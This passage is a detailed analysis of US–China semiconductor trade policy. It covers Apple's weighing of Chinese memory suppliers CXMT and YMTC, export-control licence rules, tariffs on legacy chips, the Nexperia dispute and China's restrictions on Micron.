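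Apple's need was much greater in 2026 than in 2022. In June it raised the prices of its Macs, iPads, home devices and Vision Pro headset, and blamed the cost of memory. On an earnings call on 30 July, chief executive Tim Cook spoke of "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing" and "very significant constraints" on supply. Both remarks appear in *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026), an article reposted by the office of Senator Jim Banks.

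Listing CXMT would impose licensing restrictions on what American buyers send to the company. Apple could still buy standard chips from CXMT, just as it may buy them from YMTC today. Constantin's article is therefore misleading when it describes a listing as imposing strict licensing restrictions on any American buyer.

Apple still had good reasons to want the guarantee. A listing would restrict tools and spare parts even for CXMT sites that make only older memory. If output then fell, Apple would have spent months qualifying a supplier that could not fill its orders. A listing soon after a large order would also look like a rebuke to Apple, as YMTC's listing might have in 2022 if Apple had gone ahead.

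But the guarantee would have been weak. Commerce only chairs the committee that decides on listings, and the Pentagon, which already calls CXMT a Chinese military company, is also a member. BIS can also add a company without advance notice or public comment. A promise from the Commerce Secretary would have reflected only one official's intentions, and a later administration could have ignored it.

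Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China by 8 July, without waiting for an answer, according to Constantin's *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips* (2026). A month later the tests covered several product lines, including iPhones and MacBooks, according to Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026), and Apple was seeking White House approval to use the chips in products for the Chinese market.

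### The Senate letter

Two members of Congress and Micron, one of Apple's suppliers, opposed Apple's plan to buy Chinese memory. On 16 July John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to authorise American purchases of Chinese memory. Their announcement, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), refers to a "Chinese Memory Chips Ban", although no general ban existed and a private buyer of standard chips needed no authorisation. Micron was also pressing the administration to reject Apple's plan, according to iClarified's *Apple and Micron Clash Before Trump Over Blacklisted Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Micron has a commercial interest in the decision, because it could lose sales if Apple buys from CXMT or YMTC.

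Four Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Banks and Schumer, then wrote to Cook on 29 July. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer (2026), they called the plan a "short-sighted" mistake that would make Apple dependent on a company the government had designated a Chinese military company. They asked Apple to promise by 21 August that it would not use memory from CXMT or YMTC in any product sold anywhere.

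The senators also asked whether Apple had shared technical information with the two companies and whether it had sought priority supplies from American and South Korean manufacturers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers ask Apple to drop plans to source chips* (2026). The first question was the most legally significant, because sending technical information is the part of the relationship that can require a licence.

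In their letter, the senators mainly argued that a promise to use the chips only in China "cannot be expected to hold". They pointed out that Apple could extend the chips' use worldwide with a "single procurement decision", MacRumors reports. The law would allow this, and once Apple has qualified a chip for a Chinese iPhone, it has done much of the work needed to use it elsewhere. But Apple already makes a separate iPhone for mainland China, with two physical SIM cards, so it could keep the memory separate too. From December 2027, the federal purchasing ban will also give Apple a reason to keep these chips out of American models.

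The senators added that CXMT would gain revenue and reputation wherever Apple sold the devices. They were probably more right about reputation than revenue. CXMT's factories are full, so an order from Apple would for now mostly replace orders from other customers, but Apple's approval could persuade buyers who have never considered a Chinese supplier. Han (2026), in *Apple is only the test*, describes the North American cloud market as the larger target of CXMT and YMTC.

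They also doubted that Apple would save much money, citing analysis that CXMT sometimes charges more than its rivals. Rolf Bulk, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimates that CXMT spends 20% to 30% more per bit than the three leading manufacturers. But Apple, like the PC makers, may care more about getting enough memory than about its price.

### Lutnick's answer

On 14 August Lutnick told The Wall Street Journal, when discussing Apple buying Chinese memory chips, "The Trump administration is not in favor of that." He said there had to be other solutions to the memory problem. Asked whether he had told Apple so directly, he replied, "Plainly." *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the interview and argues that Lutnick had a strong opinion but could not enforce it under the existing rules.

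That is right about the export rules but a little too strong about the Commerce Department's powers as a whole. The department can also prohibit transactions in information technology linked to foreign adversaries, and used that authority in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States. It would need a new decision to apply the same power to memory chips, and it would have trouble justifying one for phones that never leave China. Still, Apple had to consider both the existing rules and what Lutnick could do next.

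Apple had not needed a licence for the purchase, so Lutnick's remark did not refuse one. The remark also left open what he would do about the guarantee, since a government can oppose a purchase and still decide not to list the seller.

### A standard part and a customised part

Suppose Apple wants low-power DRAM for an iPhone and picks a finished chip from the supplier's catalogue. It sends an order with a part number, a quantity, a delivery date and a price. Any technical standard mentioned in the order is public, and published information is not subject to the export regulations. The supplier ships the chips to a factory in China that assembles iPhones, and Apple pays.

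Apple needs no licence to make this purchase from CXMT, or to buy flash memory from YMTC instead. It may choose among the supplier's options for speed and capacity, because doing so gives the supplier no technology. The supplier can also send Apple its own data sheets and test results, because the controls do not restrict information going from the supplier to Apple.

Suppose Apple wants a memory chip with an unusual shape, to fit on top of its processor. Apple sends an unpublished drawing of the electrical contacts, a height limit and a program for testing the finished package. Under the regulations, the drawing is technology and the program is software. If they come from Apple's engineers in California, they remain subject to the regulations wherever Apple sends them from, so an Apple employee in Shanghai could not avoid the licence by forwarding the file.

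Apple needs a licence under section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations to send YMTC even an ordinary drawing, whatever the chip is for. YMTC is on the Entity List, and its entry covers everything subject to the regulations. BIS would probably review an application with a presumption of denial.

CXMT is not on the list, so whether Apple needs a licence depends on the factory. Section 744.23 requires a licence for exports to factories that make advanced-node chips. It very likely covers CXMT's DDR5 lines and any line making modern phone memory on a similar process. Apple would therefore almost certainly need a licence to send CXMT the drawing for use in developing or producing chips at such a factory. Stanciuc writes that an American company needs a licence to share product information with either firm. That is about right in practice, but different rules apply to the two firms,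 and Apple might not need a licence for CXMT if the work took place at a factory making only older memory.

| What Apple does | CXMT | YMTC |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a standard chip and pays for it | No licence | No licence |
| Sends unpublished design information for a custom chip | Licence almost certainly needed, because of the factory (section 744.23) | Licence needed, because of the Entity List (section 744.11) |
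| Sends a faulty chip back from a laboratory in the United States | Licence needed if an advanced factory will use it to develop or produce chips | Licence needed |

YMTC's factory makes advanced-node NAND, so section 744.23 applies to YMTC too. Apple would still need a licence for the drawing even if the government took YMTC off the Entity List. Similarly, adding CXMT to the list would change less for Apple than one might expect from the argument over its request. Apple could still buy the standard chip and would still need a licence for the customised one, but the government would be less likely to grant that licence.

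Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, told the Journal that Apple customises many iPhone components but that "there isn't a lot of customization" for memory, which suggests that a standard chip would be enough. He would not confirm that Apple was testing Chinese chips, saying only that with a shortage this large "we have to look at all options", including pushing existing suppliers to produce more in the United States.

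Khan's remark is easier to accept for DRAM than for flash. According to *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (Jacobs, 2026), CXMT already mass-produces LPDDR5X, a fast version of standard phone memory. Flash needs a controller to decide where data goes and to correct errors, and Apple builds the controller for its Macs into its own processor. YMTC's NAND flash would have to work with a controller that YMTC did not design, so engineers at the two companies would have more to discuss than they would for DRAM.

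Licence rules can slow down a purchase of standard chips that they do not prohibit, because they can restrict what the buyer tells the supplier. Apple may tell CXMT that 3 chips in 1,000 failed its tests, but explaining how to change the manufacturing process would give CXMT technology for producing chips. Many customers and suppliers routinely discuss such changes during qualification. If Apple instead rejected the bad chips without explanation, problems would take longer to solve and CXMT might never meet Apple's requirements.

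### After the deadline

Apple does not appear to have answered the senators publicly by 21 August or since. It has not announced that it will buy from CXMT or YMTC, or that it has dropped the idea. The Commerce Department does not appear to have given the assurance or put CXMT on the Entity List by early December.

In late August, Han's sources said Washington could change its position and allow the purchases around the time of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi that was expected on 24 September. A Chinese leaker had also claimed that Trump wanted to use Apple's request as a bargaining chip. AppleInsider's *Trump may use Apple Chinese RAM buy request as diplomatic tool* (2026) called the idea logical but doubted that the rumour had any basis. The meeting does not seem to have led to an announced decision on Apple's request.

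The political argument may also have mattered less than CXMT's lack of spare chips. Yang (2026) pointed out in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* that Apple might not get the memory it wanted even with political approval. In September CXMT said it was open to working with "top-tier customers worldwide", without naming Apple, but its factories were reportedly running at about 95% of capacity.

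Jacobs estimates Apple's memory needs in China at 600 million gigabytes, based on 50 million devices with an average of 12 gigabytes each. At the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, this would cost about $9.1 billion. CXMT's revenue was about $17 billion in that quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If the estimate describes a year's demand, Apple would need about 13% of CXMT's sales, but CXMT had at most 5% of its capacity to spare. CXMT could fill the whole order only by selling less to its Chinese customers or by opening new factories.

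A smaller order is more plausible. Jacobs expects Apple would use CXMT for part of its production for China and keep relying on its existing suppliers.

### How far political pressure can replace a ban

Apple's request for an assurance is the strongest sign that political pressure works. The purchase was legal, and HP, Asus and Acer began similar purchases without publicly asking for an assurance. Apple spent months lobbying because it expected that a legal purchase could still be punished later.

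Apple is also unusually exposed. It attracts more attention than a budget Acer notebook does, and the seven senators addressed their letter to Apple alone. It imports most of the devices it sells in the United States, so an angry administration could hurt it with tariffs unrelated to memory. An iPhone order could also be much larger than the small quantities PC makers have bought so far. Pressure therefore tends to work best on the companies that are easiest to single out, and a smaller company may be able to buy Chinese memory quietly even if Apple can't.

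The two episodes don't show how much of Apple's restraint came from politics. In 2022 the new export controls made YMTC a riskier supplier just as the senators were objecting, and cheap flash was available elsewhere, so Apple had little reason to fight. By 2026 Apple had a strong reason to fight, and it kept testing chips after Congress objected, at least until August. If it still hasn't placed an order, CXMT's full factories could explain that just as well as Lutnick's opposition.

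If CXMT offered Apple a large supply once its new factories opened, and Apple turned it down while memory was still scarce, political pressure would be the more likely explanation. If Apple bought the chips, the public might learn of it only from Apple's supplier list or a laboratory teardown of a Chinese iPhone.

Pressure also leaves companies unsure what the government will tolerate. Under a written ban, Apple would know whether it covered phones sold only in China, what size of order it applied to and when it would end. Lutnick's statement didn't answer these questions, and he or his successor could reverse it in another interview. Apple may need months to qualify a chip and then use it for several years, so this uncertainty could be enough to make it buy elsewhere. It also gives Apple a reason to finish testing CXMT's chips, so that it can order quickly if the government changes its position.

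## Legacy logic chips: tariffs, hidden dependence and the Nexperia dispute

Apple and HP know whose memory they are buying, so they can decide whether to use a Chinese supplier. Many companies that use older logic chips can't tell whether theirs come from Chinese factories. The United States has a 50% tariff on Chinese chips, but it doesn't apply to chips imported inside finished goods. In October 2025 a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia disrupted car production by causing a shortage of parts that cost about two cents each.

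"Legacy logic" is a loose label. Besides microcontrollers, it usually includes analog chips (which handle signals such as sound and temperature), power chips (which control voltage and current), and even single transistors and diodes.

### Why products still use older chips

Most of these chips gain little from smaller transistors. A chip that switches a car's headlights may work worse with them, because smaller transistors generally break down at lower voltages. Most microcontrollers are made with processes between 20 and 180 nanometres, according to Rhodium Group, and run hundreds of times slower than a phone's processor. That is fast enough to read a temperature sensor or control a washing machine's drum.

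Carmakers also value long-established chips. A car lasts about 15 years, so the supplier has to guarantee a part for much of that time, and carmakers aim for about 10 defective parts per billion. Makers of medical devices also have reason to keep old chips, because switching to a new one can mean repeating safety tests. Weapons stay in service for decades, and Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West* lists missiles, satellites and radar among the systems that use legacy chips.

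Legacy chips made up 88% of global chip sales by volume in 2023 but only 40% by value, according to Legis1, which covers the US Congress. Demand from carmakers is growing because an electric car contains more than $1,000 of chips, compared with about $330 in a conventional car.

### Tools and capacity

The 2022 export controls do not restrict most of this production. A logic factory counts as advanced only if it makes chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, so toolmakers can generally equip a Chinese 28-nanometre line without a licence. SMIC is an exception because it has been on the Entity List since 2020. Its suppliers need licences even for ordinary tools, though the US government's stated policy in 2020 was to refuse mainly tools required only for the newest processes.

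China imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Some of that equipment will have gone to memory and advanced-logic factories, so the total is only a rough guide to investment in legacy chips.

Estimates of China's share of legacy capacity depend on which processes and factories they include. The table combines Rhodium Group's count from March 2023, market data that Legis1 cites, and forecasts from *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* (Liang and Li) and TrendForce (2025).

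| Process range | Factories | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20–45 nm | All | 27% in 2023 |
| 50–180 nm | All | About 30% in 2023, 35% by about 2028 if plans go ahead |
| 28–65 nm | Not specified | 18% in 2020, 31.5% in 2023 |
| 28 nm | Foundries | 31% in 2027 (forecast) |
| All mature processes | Probably foundries only | 34% in 2024, 47% in 2027 (forecast) |

TrendForce puts Taiwan's share of mature capacity at 43% in 2024, which leaves 23% for everyone other than Taiwan and China. That is too little to include the many factories that companies such as Texas Instruments run to make their own chips, so the 47% forecast for China probably covers only foundries. In that case, China's share of all legacy production would be lower.

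More recent figures are less detailed. According to OECD data for September 2025, summarised in *The Chip Landscape* (2025), China had the largest total capacity, at 12 to 13 million wafers a month, spread widely across the older processes. Yole Group, a market research firm, estimates that China has over 26% of the world's foundry capacity but only about 6% of chip revenue. Chinese foundries make many chips that foreign companies design and sell, and many of the other chips they make are cheap.

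### Whether China is building too much

People who say China is building too many legacy chip factories may be worried about a glut, in which surplus chips push down prices and drive out foreign manufacturers, or about dependence on China, which can grow even when chips are scarce and every factory is running at full capacity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, argued in SIA (2025) that subsidised Chinese capacity was outpacing global demand and displacing investment elsewhere. Its members compete with the Chinese producers. In 2024 Rhodium Group described the fear that Chinese factories running well below capacity would start price wars. Most of a chip factory's costs are fixed, so a factory with idle capacity can gain from any order priced above the cost of the materials and power needed to fill it.

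CSIS's *China’s Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* cites an estimate that China's chip industry was only 12% self-sufficient in 2023, which would leave it plenty of room to grow at home before it had to export a surplus. CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* also expresses doubt that Chinese firms could easily flood the market. But the 12% figure covers all chips, including advanced processors that legacy factories can't make, so the room to grow in older types may be much smaller. Chinese expansion could also lower prices abroad without any extra exports. For example, if Chinese carmakers switched from German to Chinese microcontrollers, their German supplier would have to sell its chips elsewhere.

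There was no general glut of legacy chips in 2026. Older production lines use 8-inch wafers instead of the 12-inch wafers used in newer factories. The ten largest foundries used about 80% of their 8-inch capacity in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026). By June 2026 the figure had reached 88%, and foundries had raised 8-inch prices by 5% to 15%, according to TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026). AI servers need many power chips, and TSMC and Samsung have been closing old lines to concentrate on more profitable work.

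Forecasters disagree about whether 8-inch (200mm) capacity will shrink or grow this year. TrendForce (2026) expected a 2.4% decline, while *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026), from the chip equipment makers' association SEMI, projects 3% growth. The two forecasts may cover different factories.

The evidence for growing dependence is stronger. Chinese foundries are adding nearly 70% of the new 12-inch capacity for mature chips. Taiwanese foundries are moving lines from display drivers and camera sensors to power chips, and their former customers are turning to China for stable prices and available capacity. A glut could still follow if AI spending fell, because the new factories will last for decades.

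### The Commerce Department's survey

In January 2024 the Commerce Department asked American companies where their legacy chips came from. It published the results that December in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. The respondents included 22 chip suppliers and 97 companies that put chips in their products, such as carmakers, defence contractors and medical device makers. The 97 companies had a combined revenue of nearly $3 trillion, and their products contained about $111 billion of chips, more than a sixth of global chip sales in 2023.

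| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Companies that couldn't tell whether their products contained Chinese chips | 44% |
| Companies that reported some Chinese chips | 38% |
| Companies that could say they had products with none | 17% |
| Products, by sales, that contained or probably contained at least one | 66% |
| Chinese chips as a share of all chips, by number | 2.8% |
| Chinese chips as a share of all chips, by value | 1.3% |

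A small share of chips can reach most products because each product contains so many. If every chip independently has a 2.8% chance of being Chinese, the chance that a product with *n* chips contains none is 0.972ⁿ, so the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.972ⁿ.

| Chips in the product | Expected number of Chinese chips | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 40 | 1.1 | 68% |
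| 100 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 1,700 | 48 | Almost 100% |

The average car in the survey had over 1,700 chips. Real products don't follow the formula exactly, because Chinese chips are concentrated in certain companies' goods. Three large respondents accounted for 80% of the Chinese chips the survey found, so an error by one of them could noticeably change the 2.8% figure. The figure is therefore less certain than a survey of 97 companies might suggest.

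Manufacturers struggle to trace these chips because they rarely buy them from the factory. Virtually all the Chinese-made chips in the survey came from American or European design companies, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by avoiding Chinese brands. The chips often carry no mark identifying the factory. The manufacturer may have bought them from a distributor or inside a finished circuit board, and the board's maker may treat its component list as a trade secret. For defence products with known or expected Chinese chips, companies could name the foundry in only 23% of cases. This will be a serious problem for contractors when the federal purchasing ban begins.

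Suppliers that used Chinese foundries did so mainly because of cost. The median price was 10% below the alternative. For 31% of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them, the suppliers said no other foundry was available.

The survey counted a chip as Chinese only if a Chinese-owned factory in China had processed the wafer. Adding foreign-owned factories in China raises the share of products affected from 66% to 84%. Neither figure covers chips whose wafers are processed elsewhere and then turned into finished parts in China, a step called packaging. The survey therefore left out the kind of dependence that stopped production at carmakers a year later.

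### The Section 301 tariffs

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices that are unreasonable and burden American commerce. In December 2024, USTR opened a case on China's chip industry, aimed mainly at legacy chips, and reached its finding a year later in its *Notice of Action* (2025).

USTR found that China's "targeting of the semiconductor industry for dominance" met both conditions. It cited over 100 government plans from the past 25 years, including targets of 56% of international chip sales and 80% of sales in China. It argued that state support drives out foreign companies that have to make a profit, and that China has shown it will exploit dependence by restricting exports of critical minerals such as gallium. The plans are good evidence of what China wants, but the notice doesn't estimate how many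 sales American chipmakers have lost.

USTR concluded that it should act but set the new tariff at zero for the first 18 months. The tariff comes on top of an older Section 301 tariff on Chinese chips.

| From | Older tariff | New tariff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 50% | – | 50% |
| 23 December 2025 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 23 June 2027 | 50% | Rate not yet announced | Above 50%, if the older tariff stays |

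USTR has to announce the new rate at least 30 days in advance, by 24 May 2027. It doesn't appear to have done so as of early December 2026. The law firm Sheppard Mullin argues in *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* that leaving the rate open lets President Trump adjust it when the trade truce with China expires. This seems right, since a tariff meant only to protect American factories would have had less reason to start at zero.

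The 18 tariff codes cover chips, single transistors, diodes, silicon wafers and parts. They apply to old and new processes alike, so a bare DDR5 chip from CXMT is subject to the same tariff as a microcontroller. They don't cover finished goods, although USTR had asked in its investigation about Chinese chips inside cars, medical devices and other products.

Suppose three companies sell washing machines in the United States with the same Chinese microcontroller, which costs $1. The first imports the chip from China and builds the machine in Ohio, so it pays a tariff of 50 cents. The second imports a finished control board from Vietnam, and the third imports the whole machine from Vietnam, so neither pays the chip tariff. The board and the machine may face their own tariffs, but those don't depend on the chip. Only the company with the most American production pays a tariff for using a Chinese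 chip.

The Ohio company could redesign its machine around a different chip. The FAR Council estimated an average redesign cost of $325,000 for its purchasing ban. At that cost, and with a saving of 50 cents per machine, the company would need to sell 650,000 machines to break even. It might find it easier to buy the control board from Vietnam.

Even some bare chips can avoid the tariff, because US customs has generally treated a chip as a product of the country where it was packaged. A chip that SMIC makes and that is then packaged in Malaysia may count as Malaysian.

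### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes some of the simplest chips, such as diodes and single transistors. According to the Dutch technology site IO+, it ships over 110 billion parts a year and earns about $2.06 billion from them, which works out to about 1.9 cents per part. Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The head of its Chinese business gave the 70% figure in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

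The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The following June, American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, remained Nexperia's chief executive, according to court papers cited in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

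The Dutch economy minister intervened the next day under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government accused Zhang of improperly moving money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. In a separate case brought by company officials, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent control. The government says it had no part in the court's decision.

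#### The export block and the carmakers

China blocked exports of finished parts from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October, according to Just Auto. Within two weeks, European car production was at risk (Mishra, 2025, *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute*). Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, later that month and cut production in the United States and Canada.

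Other companies make similar diodes and transistors, but carmakers couldn't just order them, because a replacement has to pass the tests for automotive parts and the maker of each electronic module has to approve it. Rivals also had no reason to keep enough spare capacity to replace billions of Nexperia's parts at short notice.

China agreed to let the blocked shipments resume as part of its 1 November trade deal with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November and called China's measures "a show of goodwill" (Dutch government, 2025).

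China's pressure seems to have worked only in part. The Dutch government dropped its order less than seven weeks after the block began, but the court measures that had removed Nexperia from Wingtech's control stayed in place.

#### One company, two supply chains

Nexperia remained split after the export block ended. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October 2025, and the Chinese business no longer followed headquarters' instructions. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management and found that the split had severely disrupted production and put customer deliveries at risk, Just Auto reported.

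Each half has since been replacing what the other used to supply. The Chinese business found Chinese suppliers of 12-inch wafers and began trial production with their wafers in July and August. It expects its three main product lines to have entirely Chinese supply chains by the end of the year. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

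Wingtech and Nexperia have also sued each other. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of the company, and in August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. In November Nexperia demanded $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to Li (2026) in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech rejects the claim.

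On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. The court also confirmed that its appointed officials could look for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the officials had already proposed a split in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would control the rest. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The two sides appear not to have settled by early December.

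#### Dependence on two-cent parts

A part's price is a poor measure of the damage its absence can do. If a car contained 500 Nexperia parts (an assumed figure), they would together cost less than $10, but the manufacturer couldn't finish the car without them. The low price also helps explain why carmakers were unprepared, since few managers would spend months approving a second supplier to save a dollar per car.

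The dispute supports the worry about "coercive leverage", although China did not act first. It cut off supplies after the Dutch intervention, which followed American pressure over Wingtech, and the Dutch headquarters later stopped its own shipments to China. A company can therefore lose ordinary parts because of Western restrictions as well as Chinese ones. The court-appointed officials still argue that export controls in several countries would endanger the business if Wingtech regained control.

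Using this leverage also hurt China. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that other manufacturers had probably taken some of the Chinese business's market share, and Nexperia's customers now have a strong reason to approve parts from other countries. But a year after the block, the replacement capacity was still under construction, so China could probably do similar damage again in the near future.

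### How legacy logic differs from commodity memory

| | Commodity memory | Legacy logic |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Three companies earn 88% of DRAM revenue | Hundreds of companies, but often only one approved source for a given part |
| Substitution | Fairly easy, because parts follow a common standard | Fairly easy for diodes and transistors, hard for most microcontrollers |
| Time to switch | Months of qualification | Months for a matching part, a year or more for a new design |
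| Cost of entry | About $20 billion for a factory | Several billion dollars for a 28-nanometre factory, far less for a company that only designs chips |

Many companies make legacy chips, but buyers have fewer alternatives than that suggests. Five companies had 82% of microcontroller sales in 2021, and their customers can't easily switch suppliers. Moving the same chip to a different foundry is also slow. The OECD's *The chip landscape* stresses that there is limited scope for substituting one factory's production for another's, and TrendForce estimates that a new design typically takes nearly a year to reach mass production. A carmaker's own tests add more time.

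A shortage of one legacy chip can stop production at a factory that needs that particular part, even though the price of most other chips may hardly change. A memory shortage, by contrast, raises prices for almost everyone, but the buyers who pay most still get their chips.

Manufacturers can protect themselves against such a halt much more cheaply than against a memory shortage. A company that builds a million cars a year, with 500 of these parts in each car at 1.9 cents apiece, could store six months' supply for about $5 million. Six months of memory for a company that builds 10 million laptops a year would cost about $1.2 billion at late-2026 prices. But a carmaker can only stockpile parts that it knows it needs, and most of these parts are inside modules that other companies build.

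## China's restrictions on Micron and the Korean memory factories in China

In May 2023, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker, more than four years before the American ban on CXMT and YMTC chips is due to begin. The regulator has made no similar decision against Samsung or SK Hynix, which make much of their memory in factories in China. Those factories depend on American tools, and since the start of 2026 they have needed yearly American licences to get them.

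### The Micron decision

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023. It cited the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and its own cybersecurity review rules, according to WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023). The CAC said it wanted to protect supply chains from "hidden dangers" in products, but named no product or suspected fault. *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, asked whether such reviews would stay narrow or become a way to ban whole companies.

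Seven weeks later, on 21 May, the CAC announced that Micron had failed its review. According to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*, the CAC said Micron's products had "serious network security risks" that endangered the supply chain of critical infrastructure, and so national security. *US Chipmaker Micron Fails China Cybersecurity Review* (Xu, 2023) translates the phrase as "potentially serious network security issues", which is closer to the Chinese wording and a weaker claim, since a potential problem need not be a fault that anyone has found.

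The CAC published no evidence. The South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases* pointed out that the agency did not say what the risks were or which products had them. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Without test results, outsiders can't check either statement. Micron's memory could have had a real weakness, but the best-known one in DRAM, Rowhammer, also affects Samsung's and SK Hynix's chips, so it wouldn't explain a decision against Micron alone.

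Many observers saw the decision as retaliation for American chip controls. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could replace its memory with Korean or Chinese parts, but could not replace Nvidia's processors. *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who said the decision was an individual case that had nothing to do with Micron's nationality.

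The decision covered all Micron products sold in China but restricted only operators of critical information infrastructure. Under Chinese rules from 2021, this infrastructure includes important networks in telecoms, energy, transport, water, finance and government. Each industry's regulator decides which companies operate such networks and notifies them, but doesn't publish a full list. A Chinese phone maker could keep buying from Micron, while a bank's data centre probably could not. The American purchasing ban also names suppliers and restricts only some buyers, and the US government hasn't published evidence of an altered chip either.

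### Micron's retreat from Chinese servers

In June 2023 Micron warned investors that about half of its revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong was at risk. That half made up a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

The total loss seems to have been smaller. China accounted for more than 10% of Micron's revenue before the decision, according to WilmerHale. TechInformed, citing Reuters, put revenue from mainland China at $3.4 billion, or 12% of the total, in the last business year before October 2025. But Micron's revenue that year was about $37 billion, and $3.4 billion is only 9% of that. At either percentage, China's share was close to what it had been before the decision.

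Micron's server business in China suffered from the CAC's decision. In October 2025 two people briefed on the plan told Reuters that Micron would stop supplying data centres in China because that business had never recovered, according to Air Freight News' *Micron to exit server chips business in China*. Micron would keep selling to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, including Lenovo, and to Chinese makers of cars and phones. Micron's *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025) acknowledged that the decision had affected the business but did not mention an exit.

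Leaving the Chinese data-centre market probably cost Micron little in 2026, because American cloud companies would buy almost any server memory it could make. The lasting harm may come later, if Chinese data centres have settled on other suppliers by the time memory is plentiful again.

Those suppliers need not be Chinese. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Exits China Server Chips* (2025) predicted that Samsung and SK Hynix would gain along with Chinese makers. The US government seems to have foreseen this. In April 2023 the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to urge its chipmakers not to fill the gap if China banned Micron.

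### Chinese preferences for domestic memory

China appears to have no published rule requiring companies to buy memory from CXMT or YMTC. The closest published rules cover government purchasing.

Since January 2026, Chinese agencies comparing bids have had to treat the price of a domestic product as 20% lower than it is. A domestic computer priced at 5,000 yuan therefore counts as 4,000 and beats an imported one at 4,200. A product counts as domestic if it is made in China, and minimum shares for Chinese components will follow for each type of product. The State Council, China's cabinet, said the policy would treat companies equally whoever owns them. Under that wording, flash memory from Samsung's factory in Xi'an should help a computer qualify as domestic just as much as flash memory from YMTC.

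A separate policy from December 2023 steers agencies towards "safe and reliable" products that a state testing centre has approved. Its first lists covered processors, operating systems and databases, not memory.

Press reports describe stronger pressure, but its terms are harder to establish. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that an unpublished order, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Neither report is about memory purchases, although a company ordered to replace foreign software may well decide to avoid foreign chips too.

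Chinese buyers have been moving towards domestic flash. YMTC had 38.5% of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% in all of 2025, according to Omdia figures in 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026). Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. These losses account for 5.5 percentage points of YMTC's 10.5-point gain, and the other 5 points came from other suppliers.

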